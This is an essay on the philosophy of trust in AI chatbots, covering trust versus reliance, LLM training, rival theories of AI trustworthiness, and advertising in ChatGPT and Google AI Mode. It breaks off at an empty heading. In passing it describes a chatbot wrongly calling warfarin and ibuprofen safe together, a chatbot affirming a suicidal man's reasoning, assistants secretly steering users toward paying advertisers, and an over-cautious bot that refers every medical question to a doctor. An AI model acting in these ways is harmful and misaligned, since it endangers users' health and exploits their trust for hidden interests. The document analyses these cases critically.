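# Whether trust in AI systems is warranted

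## What does it mean to trust something rather than rely on it?

Philosophers, psychologists, computer scientists and lawyers study trust in artificial intelligence (AI). They ask when people depend on AI systems, whether the systems deserve it, and how to tell. Much recent work concerns chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions in ordinary language on almost any subject. People who cannot check an answer have to judge its source instead. They have long done this by signs such as fluency, confidence and friendliness, which a chatbot produces whether or not its answer is right.

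Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has a bad headache when the pharmacy is closed. She asks a chatbot whether she can also take ibuprofen, and within seconds it gives a clear, kindly worded answer. Whether she trusts the chatbot is a question about her attitude. Whether it is trustworthy is a question about the chatbot, since trustworthiness consists of the properties that make trust in a person, system or institution well placed. Her trust is warranted if she has good evidence that the chatbot is competent and serves her interests in this matter.

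The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* calls trust "justified" when it is rational on the evidence and "well-grounded" when the person trusted is in fact trustworthy. Trust can be one without the other. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a medicine late at night. If she trusts it only because its tone is pleasant, and it happens to deserve her trust, then her trust is well-grounded but not justified. If she trusts it because it has a long record of correct answers about medicines, her trust is justified, but she might still get the one bad answer. Only well-grounded trust removes the danger of trusting. Justified trust reduces it, and is the kind she can achieve in that situation.

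### Reliance

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform as needed. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2026) gives a ticket seller, a microwave door and the tide as examples of what people rely on. Nobody disputes that people can rely on AI systems in the same sense.

The philosopher Richard Holton argued in 1994 that a person can rely on something happening without believing that it will; she only has to plan on the supposition that it will. She may do so because nothing better is available, as Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) note in *Honesty and Its Limits*. The woman with the headache can therefore rely on the chatbot's answer and swallow the tablet while doubting that answer, so her reliance does not settle whether she trusts the chatbot.

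### What trust adds

Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus some further factor, which they usually look for in what people feel when things go wrong. The modern discussion starts with Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Baier used the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, she observed, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them, because they relied on him without trusting him. In *Trust, Distrust, and Epistemic Injustice*, Katherine Hawley (2016) drew the same distinction using a friend and a cup of coffee. It makes sense for her to resent a friend who fails to turn up, but it would be confused to resent coffee that fails to keep her awake, although she might reasonably resent a barista who served her decaf by mistake.

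Trust also has a scope, since people usually trust someone to do a particular thing, or with a particular thing they value. In Baier's example, a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better in purple and paints it. The babysitter means well but has acted in an untrustworthy way, because the parents entrusted the babysitter only with the child. Within its scope, though, trust leaves the other party some discretion, which close supervision reduces. If the woman checks every line of the chatbot's answer against the leaflet in the medicine box, she is using the chatbot but hardly trusting it.

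Philosophers disagree about what trust requires beyond reliance. A pharmacist is a convenient test case because everyone accepts that a pharmacist is the sort of thing a person can trust.

Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance by its dependence on goodwill. A customer who trusts her pharmacist counts on him to care, at least minimally, whether she comes to harm, and accepts that he could harm her if he didn't care. People can trust someone while also relying on them in other ways. Baier's shopper relies on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to keep poisoned food off the shelves, and also trusts him to want his customers unharmed. One objection is that relying on goodwill isn't necessary for trust, because people seem to trust strangers without assuming any goodwill in them. Another is that it isn't sufficient, because a confidence trickster in Holton's example relies on his victim's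 goodwill without trusting the victim.

Russell Hardin, a political scientist, argued that self-interest separates trust from reliance. *Internet Capital* (Hardin 2004) restates his view that I trust you when I am quite sure that you value our continuing relationship enough to make my interests part of your own. He called this "encapsulated interest". For example, a pharmacist who wants a customer to come back next month has a reason of his own to keep her well. Critics reply that such a reason can leave out the interests that matter most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants them around to daydream about. He wants the relationship to continue and he reliably treats them well, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew why.

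Holton's own proposal is that a person who trusts takes what he called the participant stance. She treats the pharmacist as responsible for what he does, and she is ready to feel betrayed if he fails her. This explains why betrayal goes with trust, but it leaves unclear when the feeling is justified. Hawley pointed out that a man may come to rely on his partner to cook every evening, and regard her throughout as a responsible adult, without dinner becoming a matter of trust between them.

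Hawley answers that the partner never took on a commitment to cook. On her account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. Commitments can be explicit or implied, and many come with a role. The pharmacist's job commits him to warning about dangerous combinations whether or not he likes the customer, and he is trustworthy in that respect if he gives the warning, whatever his motive. To distrust someone is to believe that they have a commitment but refuse to rely on them to meet it. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* applies this to a doctor who suggests something other than opioids. The patient has no ground for distrust, since the doctor never had a commitment to prescribe them. Andrew Kirton offers a counterexample. A sailor struggling in the water trusts his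 rescuers to ignore their standing duty to save the officers first, because the officers are fairly safe on lifeboats. When the rescuers follow the duty, he feels betrayed, even though they kept their commitment.

None of the four accounts has won general agreement, and Kelsall has challenged their shared premise by arguing that trust need not involve reliance at all. Philosophers also disagree about whether a machine could meet any of the four conditions. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues, 2025) holds that a robot can disappoint people but cannot, strictly speaking, betray them. The woman can address her practical problem without settling these disputes, because the rival theories agree that a trustworthy party must at least be able and disposed to do the thing in question.

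### Competence and motive

Trust can therefore go wrong in two ways. The familiar one is that someone could help but chooses not to. The other is that someone means well but still lets us down. In a blog post in *Featured Philosop-her*, Hawley (2015) described a colleague who cannot say no, takes on too much and does slapdash work, and a man who sincerely overestimates his own skill. Speakers can likewise be untrustworthy because they lie or because they honestly think they know more than they do. Hawley thought that many of us fail in the honest way much more often than through deliberate dishonesty.

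Knowing the limits of one's competence matters especially when giving answers. Hawley argued that we don't expect a trustworthy informant to know everything, but we do expect her to judge her own competence and speak only where she has it. A pharmacist who says "I'd have to look that up" is more useful than one who usually guesses well but sounds the same when he guesses badly. The opposite fault, which Hawley called over-caution, is to hedge every statement and promise nothing so as never to be caught out. A chatbot that answered every medical question with advice to see a doctor would seldom be wrong, but it would be little help to someone who has a headache when the pharmacy is closed.

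Failures of competence and failures of motive call for different evidence. A record of correct answers is good evidence of competence but weaker evidence of motive, since a party whose interests usually match the customer's will look loyal until those interests diverge. Even competence is hard for an outsider to assess. Hardin remarked that most of us cannot fully judge our doctors or lawyers, because we do not know what they know. He thought his own students often could not judge their teachers' competence either, only how much the teachers moved or entertained them. People deal with this partly by using someone else's judgement, such as that of a neighbour who recommends a plumber or a professional body that tests its members.

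### How a chatbot is made

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a system trained to predict what comes next in a text. Its developers start with an enormous quantity of writing, split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every point in the text, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. It writes an answer by choosing one token, adding it to the text and predicting again. At this stage, however, it continues documents more readily than it answers questions, so the developers train it further, commonly on examples of good answers and then on people's preferences. In a common form of preference training, human raters compare two answers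 to the same question and mark the better one. A second model learns from these marks to predict which answers raters will like, and the developers adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Many developers also train their models on mathematics and programming problems, where software can check the result.

The model gets most of its knowledge from learning to predict text. Much of what people have written about warfarin is true, so the probable continuation is often correct, but this training rewards matching the text and does not separately test for truth. Preference training shapes the manner of the answers. It also supplies much of what the system has in place of a motive, because it determines what the system tends towards when several answers are possible. It favours answers that people approve of, and a rater who knows no pharmacology may well approve of a clear, reassuring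 answer that is wrong. The company decides whom to hire as raters and what to tell them to look for.

### Too much reliance and too little

Suppose the chatbot wrongly answers that the two medicines are safe together. Ibuprofen taken with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding, and doctors generally advise against the combination. If the woman takes the tablet because of this answer, she over-relies on the chatbot: she accepts an output she should have checked or rejected. Now suppose the chatbot correctly warns her, but she takes the tablet because she thinks nothing a computer produces about medicine is worth reading. This is under-reliance, and here it exposes her to the same risk of bleeding. Calibrated reliance means relying on the system when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong.

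Researchers sometimes describe calibration as a matter of how much people trust a system. Wacquez and colleagues, for instance, define it as trust that matches a robot's true capabilities, neither so low that people leave a useful machine idle nor so high that they misuse it. With a chatbot, people also need some way to tell which answers to trust. Someone who accepts half the answers of a system that is right half the time has the right overall level of trust, but may have accepted all the wrong answers. A system that is excellent on common drugs and poor on rare ones gives users little help in telling its good answers from its bad ones if every answer reads equally well.

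People can hold back from relying on something without under-relying on it or distrusting it. In Hawley's example, a neighbour offers to look after her garden. If Hawley has no idea how dependable the neighbour is, she lacks trust because she lacks evidence, not because she thinks badly of the neighbour. A person who has never used a chatbot for medical questions, and phones a night pharmacy instead, may be in the same position.

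Over-reliance and under-reliance are also facts about what people do, whereas trust is an attitude, and one can change without the other. The woman may report little trust in chatbots on a questionnaire and still take the tablet because she has no one else to ask. A study of how much people say they trust a system can therefore reach different results from a study of how often they follow its advice, and both can be correct. Drawing on systematic reviews, Ferrario concludes that experiments on trust in AI have not yet produced a consistent body of evidence, and he attributes this partly to the lack of a coherent theory behind them. He proposes treating reliance as the more basic thing to study, since researchers can observe it directly and compare it with how well the system performs.

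## Can an AI system be trusted, or only relied on?

Suppose a woman on warfarin asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache. It tells her the two are safe together, so she takes the tablet and ends up in hospital with internal bleeding. Afterwards she says she trusted the chatbot. Many philosophers would say she relied on it but did not trust it, while others think "trusted" is the right word. Which view is correct affects what she can complain about, and to whom.

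In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI". One of its own members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the guiding idea "conceptual nonsense", because in his view only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, reject this view, but they first set it out as an argument:

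1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, has goodwill, or keeps moral obligations towards the person who trusts it.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

If the argument is sound, the word "untrustworthy" can describe a swindler but not an AI system. Calling a chatbot untrustworthy would be a category mistake, like calling a number green.

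The argument also differs from advice not to trust AI. *Intentional machines*, a 2022 defence of trust in medical AI by Starke and colleagues, separates the claim that people cannot trust AI from the claim that they should not, because it is too dangerous. *Before and beyond trust*, by Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues, argues as a matter of policy that trust is at best an ineffective basis for the public's relationship with medical AI, and at worst an inappropriate one. Someone could agree with that and still think that trust in AI is possible.

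### Feelings and blame

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, defends the argument by breaking trust into five parts. Someone who trusts another party is confident that it will do a certain thing, believes it is competent to do so, and is vulnerable if it doesn't. They may also feel betrayed if it fails them, and they expect it to act from the right sort of motive. Ryan accepts that AI systems can meet the first three conditions, so his case rests on betrayal and motive. Passengers can be confident in a self-driving car, for example, and engineers may be able to make an incompetent system competent, as they did with chess programs.

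Theories that tie trust to goodwill, such as Baier's, require a particular motive. Karen Jones, who also defends a goodwill theory, held that the trusted party must be moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. A friend who keeps a secret only to stay out of trouble does not qualify. Ryan argues that AI systems do not qualify either, because they feel nothing and therefore nothing matters to them. Other theories tie trust to what the trusted party ought to do. On these theories, the trusted party must understand what someone has entrusted to it, be free to act otherwise, and be a fitting target of blame if it fails. Sometimes it ought to break the trust. In Ryan's example, a man learns that his friend is holding a kidnapped politician in his basement and has to decide whether to keep the secret. Ryan holds that no AI system can bear this kind of responsibility.

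The remaining theories treat trust as simply a well-founded prediction. AI systems pass this test easily, but Ryan replies that it is a test for reliance, not trust. He borrows Nancy Potter's example of an employer who treats the women on his staff well because he fears legal sanctions. A purely predictive theory would count the women's reliance on him as trust. Ryan also draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who observed that competent people with the same evidence should agree on how reliable someone is, but may differ over whether to trust him. People even trust those with a poor record, as they may have to when they make peace with a former enemy.

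Ryan's case for the premise about feeling is dated. He confined his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific or limited tasks, and described a machine's emotional reactions as responses that someone had programmed in advance. Today's chatbots answer questions on almost any subject, and nobody writes their replies beforehand. This does not show that a chatbot feels anything, but the premise now needs support from a theory of what feeling requires, which Ryan's remarks about programming do not provide.

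The premise about responsibility is stronger. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to take responsibility for what it does. Ryan answers that companies already have to make their products safe, and that it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash because the car made its own decisions. He worries that calling AI trustworthy makes such excuses easier. But even if a machine could be responsible, its maker could be responsible too. A patient who receives the wrong medicine can blame both the pharmacist and the pharmacy chain that left the pharmacist alone on a double shift.

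### What trust is for

Pepijn Al's *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) reaches much the same conclusion as Ryan by asking what trust does. People are vulnerable because they depend on one another, and trust reduces that vulnerability. A trustworthy person who knows that someone is counting on her has an extra reason to come through, though other reasons may outweigh it. In a summary of the article, *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Al says that depending on a car does not make it less likely to break down, and trusting YouTube's recommendations does not improve them. Trust cannot reduce vulnerability when the other party cannot respond to it, so Al concludes that people should direct it at those who can, such as the developers.

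One objection is that many people do feel trust in AI systems, and a theory should not deny that they do. Pepijn Al's answer rests on the function of trust. Whatever a driver feels towards her navigation app, the feeling cannot change how the app behaves. Ryan replies more bluntly that such trust is misplaced. But this concedes that people do trust AI systems, so it shows at most that no AI system deserves that trust.

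Another objection is that people trust dogs and courts, which are not people either. Pepijn Al replies that a dog can respond to its owner's trust and that an institution can respond through the people who work in it. He accepts that a hospital whose staff were indifferent to their patients' trust would not be trustworthy, even if its care was perfect. This is an awkward consequence, because many patients would still be glad to trust that hospital.

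Pepijn Al's argument works better for YouTube than for a chatbot. If the woman types that she is alone and is counting on the answer, her words become part of the text from which the model predicts, and its answer may well be more careful. Telling a chatbot "I'm counting on you" can therefore have some of the same effect as telling a friend. Al could reply that the model responds only to the words, which would have the same effect if she typed them without trusting it. But a pharmacist can't see into her mind either, and an insincere appeal might move him just as much. Al's reply needs a difference between taking someone's dependence as a reason and merely producing different output when she mentions it. Such a difference probably exists, but explaining it seems to require the understanding and motives that an argument from function was supposed to avoid.

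### Obligations from functions

*Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Simion and Kelp 2023) argues that theories of this kind are too closely modelled on humans. People ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and the answer can be yes or no. They would still ask if they learned that the car has no goodwill. The paper therefore defines trustworthiness without mentioning psychology, as a strong enough disposition to meet one's obligations. The context determines which obligations matter and how strong the disposition must be.

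On Simion and Kelp's account, a machine's obligations come from its functions, and some functions come from design. A designer intends a knife to cut, so a blunt knife fails to do what it should. But design cannot be the only source. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-diagnosis system whose design leaves it unable to recognise the most common tumours. It works as planned, but it is clearly less trustworthy than a rival that finds them. They use the same case against a simple extension of Hawley's theory, in which a machine's design would take the place of commitments.

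So they add functions that come from history, which philosophers call etiological. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts pumped blood, this benefited the creatures that had them, and the benefit helps to explain why hearts still exist. Diagnostic systems likewise still exist partly because such systems find tumours. A system that misses tumours fails an obligation even if it works as designed, because history overrides design where the two conflict. The account also explains why different systems have different requirements. A credit-scoring system should explain its decisions, since people refused a mortgage need to know how to improve their scores. A diagnostic system may have to explain much less to patients, because they would understand little of it.

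The weak point in Simion and Kelp's account is the step from function to obligation. A heart is supposed to beat, but nobody thinks a failing heart has broken an obligation to its owner. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues are not convinced that a tool can have the kind of commitments or obligations that would ground trustworthiness. Like Holton, they think that to trust or distrust something is to treat it as a person. However, they give little argument for doubting Simion and Kelp's account, and they concede that if it succeeds, even a system without agency could be honest or dishonest.

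Nejati-Mehr and colleagues leave open whether an AI system could ever be a person, and ask only that developers be consistent. On their definition, an honest act gives others good reason to trust, so honesty makes sense only for something that people can aptly trust. Anthropic describes its model Claude in the language of character and friendship, so it can coherently want Claude to be honest, whether or not that description is correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" whose safety would depend partly on its having no agency and partly on its honesty. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think that a system without agency cannot be honest, and that Bengio should call it reliable instead.

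*Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, a short critical note, grants that the account works elegantly for cancer diagnosis, but argues that if it were extended straightforwardly to systems with other kinds of function, too many of them would count as untrustworthy.

Chatbots are a hard case for any theory based on functions, because it is unclear what they are for. People use them to draft letters, look up medicines and have someone to talk to. If chatbots stay in use partly because people enjoy agreeable answers, then giving agreeable answers may be one of their functions, and a soothing falsehood about ibuprofen would fulfil it. Simion and Kelp could reply that this falsehood does the user no good, and that only benefits count. That reply works better for the ibuprofen case than for a lonely person who benefits from the comfort rather than the facts.

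Nejati-Mehr and colleagues describe a related difficulty about roles. They discuss a Belgian man, deeply worried about climate change, who died by suicide after a chatbot confirmed that his death would reduce his carbon footprint. They argue that a professor could honestly discuss such a claim in a university seminar, while a friend would wonder why he was asking and a therapist might refuse to answer. People know roughly what to expect of professors, friends and therapists, but nobody has settled which of these a chatbot is supposed to resemble. So although the outcome was terrible, nobody can say exactly which standard the chatbot failed to meet.

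### A second kind of trust

Zanotti and colleagues argue that the word "trust" can apply to AI without meaning what it means between people. They doubt that comparing definitions will settle the dispute, because philosophers disagree even about which relationships count as trust and so have no agreed examples for testing a theory. They ask instead what the notion of trustworthy AI is useful for.

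Zanotti and colleagues argue that calling an AI system "reliable" leaves out too much. Systems that detect skin cancer from photographs have matched or beaten doctors in tests, yet some of them do significantly worse on dark skin. The systems' workings are also opaque, and it may be unclear who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis. Zanotti and colleagues want one word that covers accuracy, fairness, transparency and human oversight, and they think "trustworthy" is the best candidate.

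Zanotti and colleagues argue that this is more than a change of label because both kinds of trust share a core. Each combines reliability with an ethical element and offers some assurance to a person at risk. Someone who climbs a rickety ladder while a colleague holds it cannot be certain that the colleague will pay attention, but she can draw some assurance from the colleague's moral obligation not to let her fall on purpose. With an AI system, fairness, transparency and oversight are meant to provide that assurance. They do not extend this account to lifts and thermostats, because AI systems are more autonomous, harder to understand, and increasingly involved in important decisions.

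A critic might ask why we could not add the ethical requirements to the concept of reliance, which would avoid suggesting that the machine is responsible. Zanotti and colleagues answer that this would encourage people to treat ethics as a technical matter for designers, and that reliance does not capture risk and vulnerability. Neither answer is very strong. Designers have to build in much of a system's fairness and transparency whatever we call the result, and a climber who relies on a rope is also vulnerable. The skin-cancer example is also partly a failure of reliability, since a system that misses cancers on dark skin is unreliable for patients with dark skin. Zanotti and colleagues show that "trustworthy AI" can have a coherent meaning, but they make a weaker case that people need the term when people could list the requirements one by one.

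### Trust without an agent

People say they trust Google Maps to find the fastest route, or worry that they can't trust a phone battery. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, points out that the dominant theories of trust have to treat such remarks as metaphors or mistakes. Several recent theories take them literally. C. Thi Nguyen holds that to trust something is to rely on it without questioning its reliability, so a climber can trust a rope and a walker can trust the ground. In 2020, Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò defined a simple form of trust as being willing to rely on something without gathering further information about what it can do. Philip Nickel's theory is closer to the traditional ones. On his view, a doctor trusts a diagnostic system when she gives it discretion over something of value and expects it to serve its proper purpose. If it fails, she blames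 the designer.

Viehoff uses Baier's example of Kant's neighbours to argue that these theories conflict with the older ones, rather than describing different things. Baier meant the example to show reliance without trust, but if the neighbours had stopped checking whether Kant was on time, Nguyen would have to say that they trusted him. A parent can also trust a babysitter and still ring home at nine o'clock, which is hard to reconcile with a theory on which trust means not checking.

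In recent work, Ferrario goes further and treats trust as a measurable property of reliance rather than as a relationship. On this view, anyone who relies on a system also trusts it to some degree, and trusts it more as she spends less effort checking it or becomes more confident that it will succeed. His example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob relies on the system as appropriately as his colleagues do, since he is as good as they are at accepting its correct predictions and rejecting its wrong ones. But he trusts it less, because he keeps consulting the documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions, and has an engineer build him a special interface for examining how it works. Even if hospital rules oblige him to keep checking, his trust can still grow as he becomes more confident.

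This gives researchers something to measure, but it has the odd implication that the woman would have trusted the chatbot a little even if she had swallowed the tablet while seriously doubting the answer. Most philosophers would say that in that case she did not trust it at all, and Ferrario expects some of them to remain unpersuaded. He sees no consensus or end to the debate, and argues that modelling trust in AI on trust between people is a choice that needs defending. He also acknowledges that nobody has yet systematically tested his model on real users.

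Viehoff argues that if AI systems are not the sort of thing people can trust, then people cannot distrust them either, and anyone who wants to warn others about a system loses a useful word. Both sides had largely neglected this point. Ryan could reply that the critic should call the system unreliable and distrust the company, which would be enough in many cases. Viehoff thinks either concept of trust would serve a community whose members all used it the same way and knew what they meant by it, but in practice people use the word differently.

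### What the injured woman can complain of

On Ryan's theory, the chatbot has disappointed the woman as a broken lift might, but it has not betrayed her. The people who built and deployed it may have betrayed her if they neglected its safety. Pepijn Al agrees and adds a practical reason for complaining to people, which is that blaming a navigation app's developers might change the next route it suggests, while blaming the app will not.

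On Simion and Kelp's account, she can complain about the chatbot itself. If one of its functions is to give correct information about medicines, she can call it untrustworthy in that respect, and the company cannot defend it by saying it worked as designed. Zanotti and colleagues would also ask whether the company had been open about the chatbot's limits, whether the chatbot served some groups of users worse than others, and who was overseeing it. On their view, a single error by a well-tested and openly documented system might give her little ground for calling it untrustworthy, even if the error hurt her badly.

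Nguyen's theory implies that she was right to say she trusted the chatbot if she had stopped questioning its answers. This describes her state of mind but doesn't identify anyone she could blame. Nickel's theory also implies that she trusted the chatbot, and that her resentment belongs with its designers. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues would first have to decide whether it is apt to treat the chatbot as a person. If it is, the chatbot acted dishonestly by making a confident statement without adequate evidence to someone who was likely to act on it and had a great deal to lose. Otherwise, it was a tool that failed to work.

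Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, argues that both sides of the debate miss something. She quotes Hawley's remark that it would be inappropriate to demand an apology from a collapsed shelf, but thinks that an AI system which makes serious decisions without supervision is morally more complicated than a shelf. The stakes alone cannot explain the difference, because a collapsing bridge can kill just as a faulty self-driving car can, and nobody expects a bridge to apologise. If there is a difference, it must lie in how these systems make decisions, so the debate returns to what happens inside them.

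### What depends on the answer

None of these theories frees the developers from blame. They differ over whether the woman can also hold something against the machine, and over how the word "trustworthy" affects people's judgement. Ryan fears that the word will lead people to excuse companies, but he supports this prediction with argument, not with evidence of how people react.

The dispute matters more for how people understand a label such as "trustworthy AI". Ryan would replace it with "reliable AI". In engineering the two phrases may already mean much the same. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports that the most common view in technical fields is that people should trust a system if a technical evaluation shows that it reliably does what its designers intended. Under Simion and Kelp's definition, a trustworthy system would also have to fulfil any functions it has that its designers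 did not intend. Zanotti and colleagues would add fairness, transparency and oversight. A company could therefore truthfully call its chatbot trustworthy in the engineers' sense, while a customer took the word to mean that the chatbot, or someone behind it, was looking after her interests.

Pharmacists can measure how often the chatbot gives wrong answers about warfarin by asking it several hundred questions to which they know the answers. The error rate will be the same whether Ryan is right or Simion and Kelp are.

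## Is the user trusting the chatbot or the company behind it?

A chatbot's error rate does not show whose interests it serves. Suppose the woman with the headache asks what she can take instead of ibuprofen. The chatbot suggests an occasional dose of paracetamol, then names a brand that costs four times as much as the pharmacy's own. Pharmacists would mark the answer correct. But if the manufacturer paid for the mention, she has spent extra for someone else's benefit, and a company, not the chatbot, agreed to the deal.

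### Friends and services

In his 2023 talk *AI and Trust*, the computer-security expert Bruce Schneier argues that people will confuse the chatbot with the company behind it, and that companies will profit from the confusion. He starts by distinguishing interpersonal trust, which is trust in a particular person's character and intentions, from social trust, which is confidence in strangers and services whose motives we don't know. Morals and reputation support interpersonal trust, while laws and security technologies support social trust. Someone who wants a parcel taken across town can ask a friend or pay the post office. Both will probably deliver it, but only the post office can do this for millions of strangers. Social trust also has drawbacks, because it works through rules that mostly ignore context and can build in prejudice.

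Schneier argues that because we use the word "trust" for both friends and services, we treat companies as friends when they are services. He calls this a category error, and thinks companies encourage it with mascots and chatty social media accounts. He expects AI to make it worse because we tend to assume that things are the same on the inside as on the surface. That assumption works for people, and it does little harm with a government office, which is as bureaucratic inside as it feels to deal with. But a chatbot talks like a person, when it is a system that a company trained and gave instructions the user can't see. Schneier thinks this gap between how a system appears and how it works is wider than any we have met before. He also considers the humanlike interface a design choice, since companies could make their systems look more like search engines.

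Schneier calls many online services "double agents" because they appear to work for the user but secretly work for their owners too. Amazon's search results, for example, include products whose sellers paid for their position. A chatbot could similarly favour hotels that pay its owner, and its conversational manner would help hide this. It would also know far more about the user than a search engine does, and the user might have no good alternative.

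Schneier calls this failure hidden exploitation and lists five others. An AI system may be a tool for outright fraud. Users may think it more expert than it is because it sounds confident, believe it can do something it can't, expect it to behave the same way twice, or assume it will obey the law. Exploitation and fraud require someone who gains at the user's expense, but the other four could happen even if the company cared only about its users.

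### Does the argument need confusion?

Schneier uses search engines as an example of a design that is obviously a service, but he also uses Google's search results as an example of a double agent. Hardly anyone mistakes a search engine for a friend, so a company can exploit its users' trust even when they don't make that mistake. A user may know that she is dealing with a company but overestimate how well the law protects her. This would be misplaced social trust, and making the chatbot sound less human would not correct it.

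Knowing that they are talking to a machine does not always protect people from forming emotional bonds with it, according to evidence cited by Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*

A user can also enjoy an evening's conversation with a chatbot without thinking it cares about him, just as a reader can be fond of a character in a novel. He goes wrong only if he concludes from that enjoyment that the chatbot's advice about insurance serves his interests. Schneier could reply that this conclusion is hard to resist, and that a company can exploit the fondness itself, as some companion apps do. That may well be true, but then the problem is how the company uses his attachment, and he may not be confused about what the chatbot is.

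### Competence and alignment

Manzini and colleagues distinguish two targets of trust, the AI assistant and its developers, and two grounds for it, competence and alignment. The assistant must be able to do what it is supposed to do and be aligned with the user's values and interests. The developers need the skill to build such an assistant and the motives and commitments to build one that serves the user. A user's trust is justified if her evidence supports all of this.

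Alignment can fail by accident. For example, a medical assistant trained on a Reddit forum where amateurs discuss their illnesses may give persuasive but unsafe advice. Alignment can also fail because the assistant does what its developers intended. In one of the paper's examples, a user thinks of her assistant as a trusted friend who books holidays to suit her, but it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access. She would not discover this by checking whether the bookings go through.

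Manzini and colleagues want evidence at three levels. At the design level, developers should test their assistants, study how people use them and monitor them after release. At the organisational level, companies should make claims precise enough for others to prove false, and have their models tested by teams that didn't build them. Outside auditors and regulators should then check the companies, because commercial goals may conflict with users' interests. The better this evidence, the less users have to take on trust, although it can never remove all uncertainty.

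Grading a chatbot's answers tests its competence. To check its alignment, an outsider may need to see the company's contracts with advertisers, the chatbot's hidden instructions and the answers that training rewarded. A user can see none of these, so she has to rely mostly on other people for evidence about alignment. Those people may not know which company to investigate, because one firm often trains the model and another builds the product.

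### Trust in the people behind it

Some philosophers who doubt that anyone can trust a machine say users can trust it in a derived sense, by trusting the people who design and test it. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) goes further with a relational account, in which trust in AI is trust in the relationships that the AI system mediates, including those with developers, deployers and lawmakers. If a design encourages emotional attachment that leads to deception, the designers themselves have violated norms of honesty and respect.

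Amugongo and colleagues draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy which holds that someone becomes a person through relationships with others. They argue mainly against the idea, common in regulation, that trustworthiness is a property an auditor can certify. They want developers to work with communities over many years and to record whom they consulted. They also think that people who have suffered surveillance or discrimination may reasonably distrust a system that passes every audit.

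This conflicts with Schneier's argument that societies need laws and technologies because personal relationships don't scale. Both views have a point. A hospital can build a long relationship with the community whose patients its diagnostic system will serve, and healthcare is one of the two uses that Amugongo and colleagues discuss. OpenAI cannot do the same with more than a billion users. Most of them will never meet its staff, so trusting the people behind ChatGPT means trusting the organisation, which is social trust again. Even if those staff are honest and kind, the company can still have strong reasons to favour its advertisers.

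### Advertising in chatbots

Those reasons became much stronger in 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called the combination of advertising and AI "unsettling", as Schneier and a data scientist recall in *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (early 2026). OpenAI launched advertisements in ChatGPT that February. Within 200 days they were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October, ChatGPT had advertisements in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, up from 20,000 advertisers in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

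Perplexity, Microsoft and Amazon have also put advertisements in their chatbots. Google shows them in AI Mode, its conversational search service, and in October 2026 it announced an expansion to ten more countries and to follow-up questions in the United States (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) describes sponsored phones and phone cases appearing well into a conversation. Google has reason to keep adding advertisements. Its search revenue grew more slowly for a second straight quarter, and Google said this was partly because AI Mode earns less (Southern, 2026, *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*).

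Advertising benefits users by helping to pay for the free version of ChatGPT. Both companies also promise clear labels. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI also says advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that its rules help keep advertisements out of sensitive or emotionally vulnerable conversations. If OpenAI keeps these promises, the woman might see a labelled advertisement for paracetamol next to an answer that nobody has paid to change, or no advertisement at all. The conversation would still be useful to advertisers, because OpenAI uses a language model to work out what users want over several turns and to run the auctions for advertising space (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*).

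Outsiders would find it hard to confirm that advertising never affects a chatbot's answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that an answer can be accurate and balanced and still steer people towards whatever earns the company money. The effect might build up over many conversations, as a system repeatedly favours certain brands. To measure it, an investigator would have to estimate what each user would have done without the advertising.

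### Would users notice?

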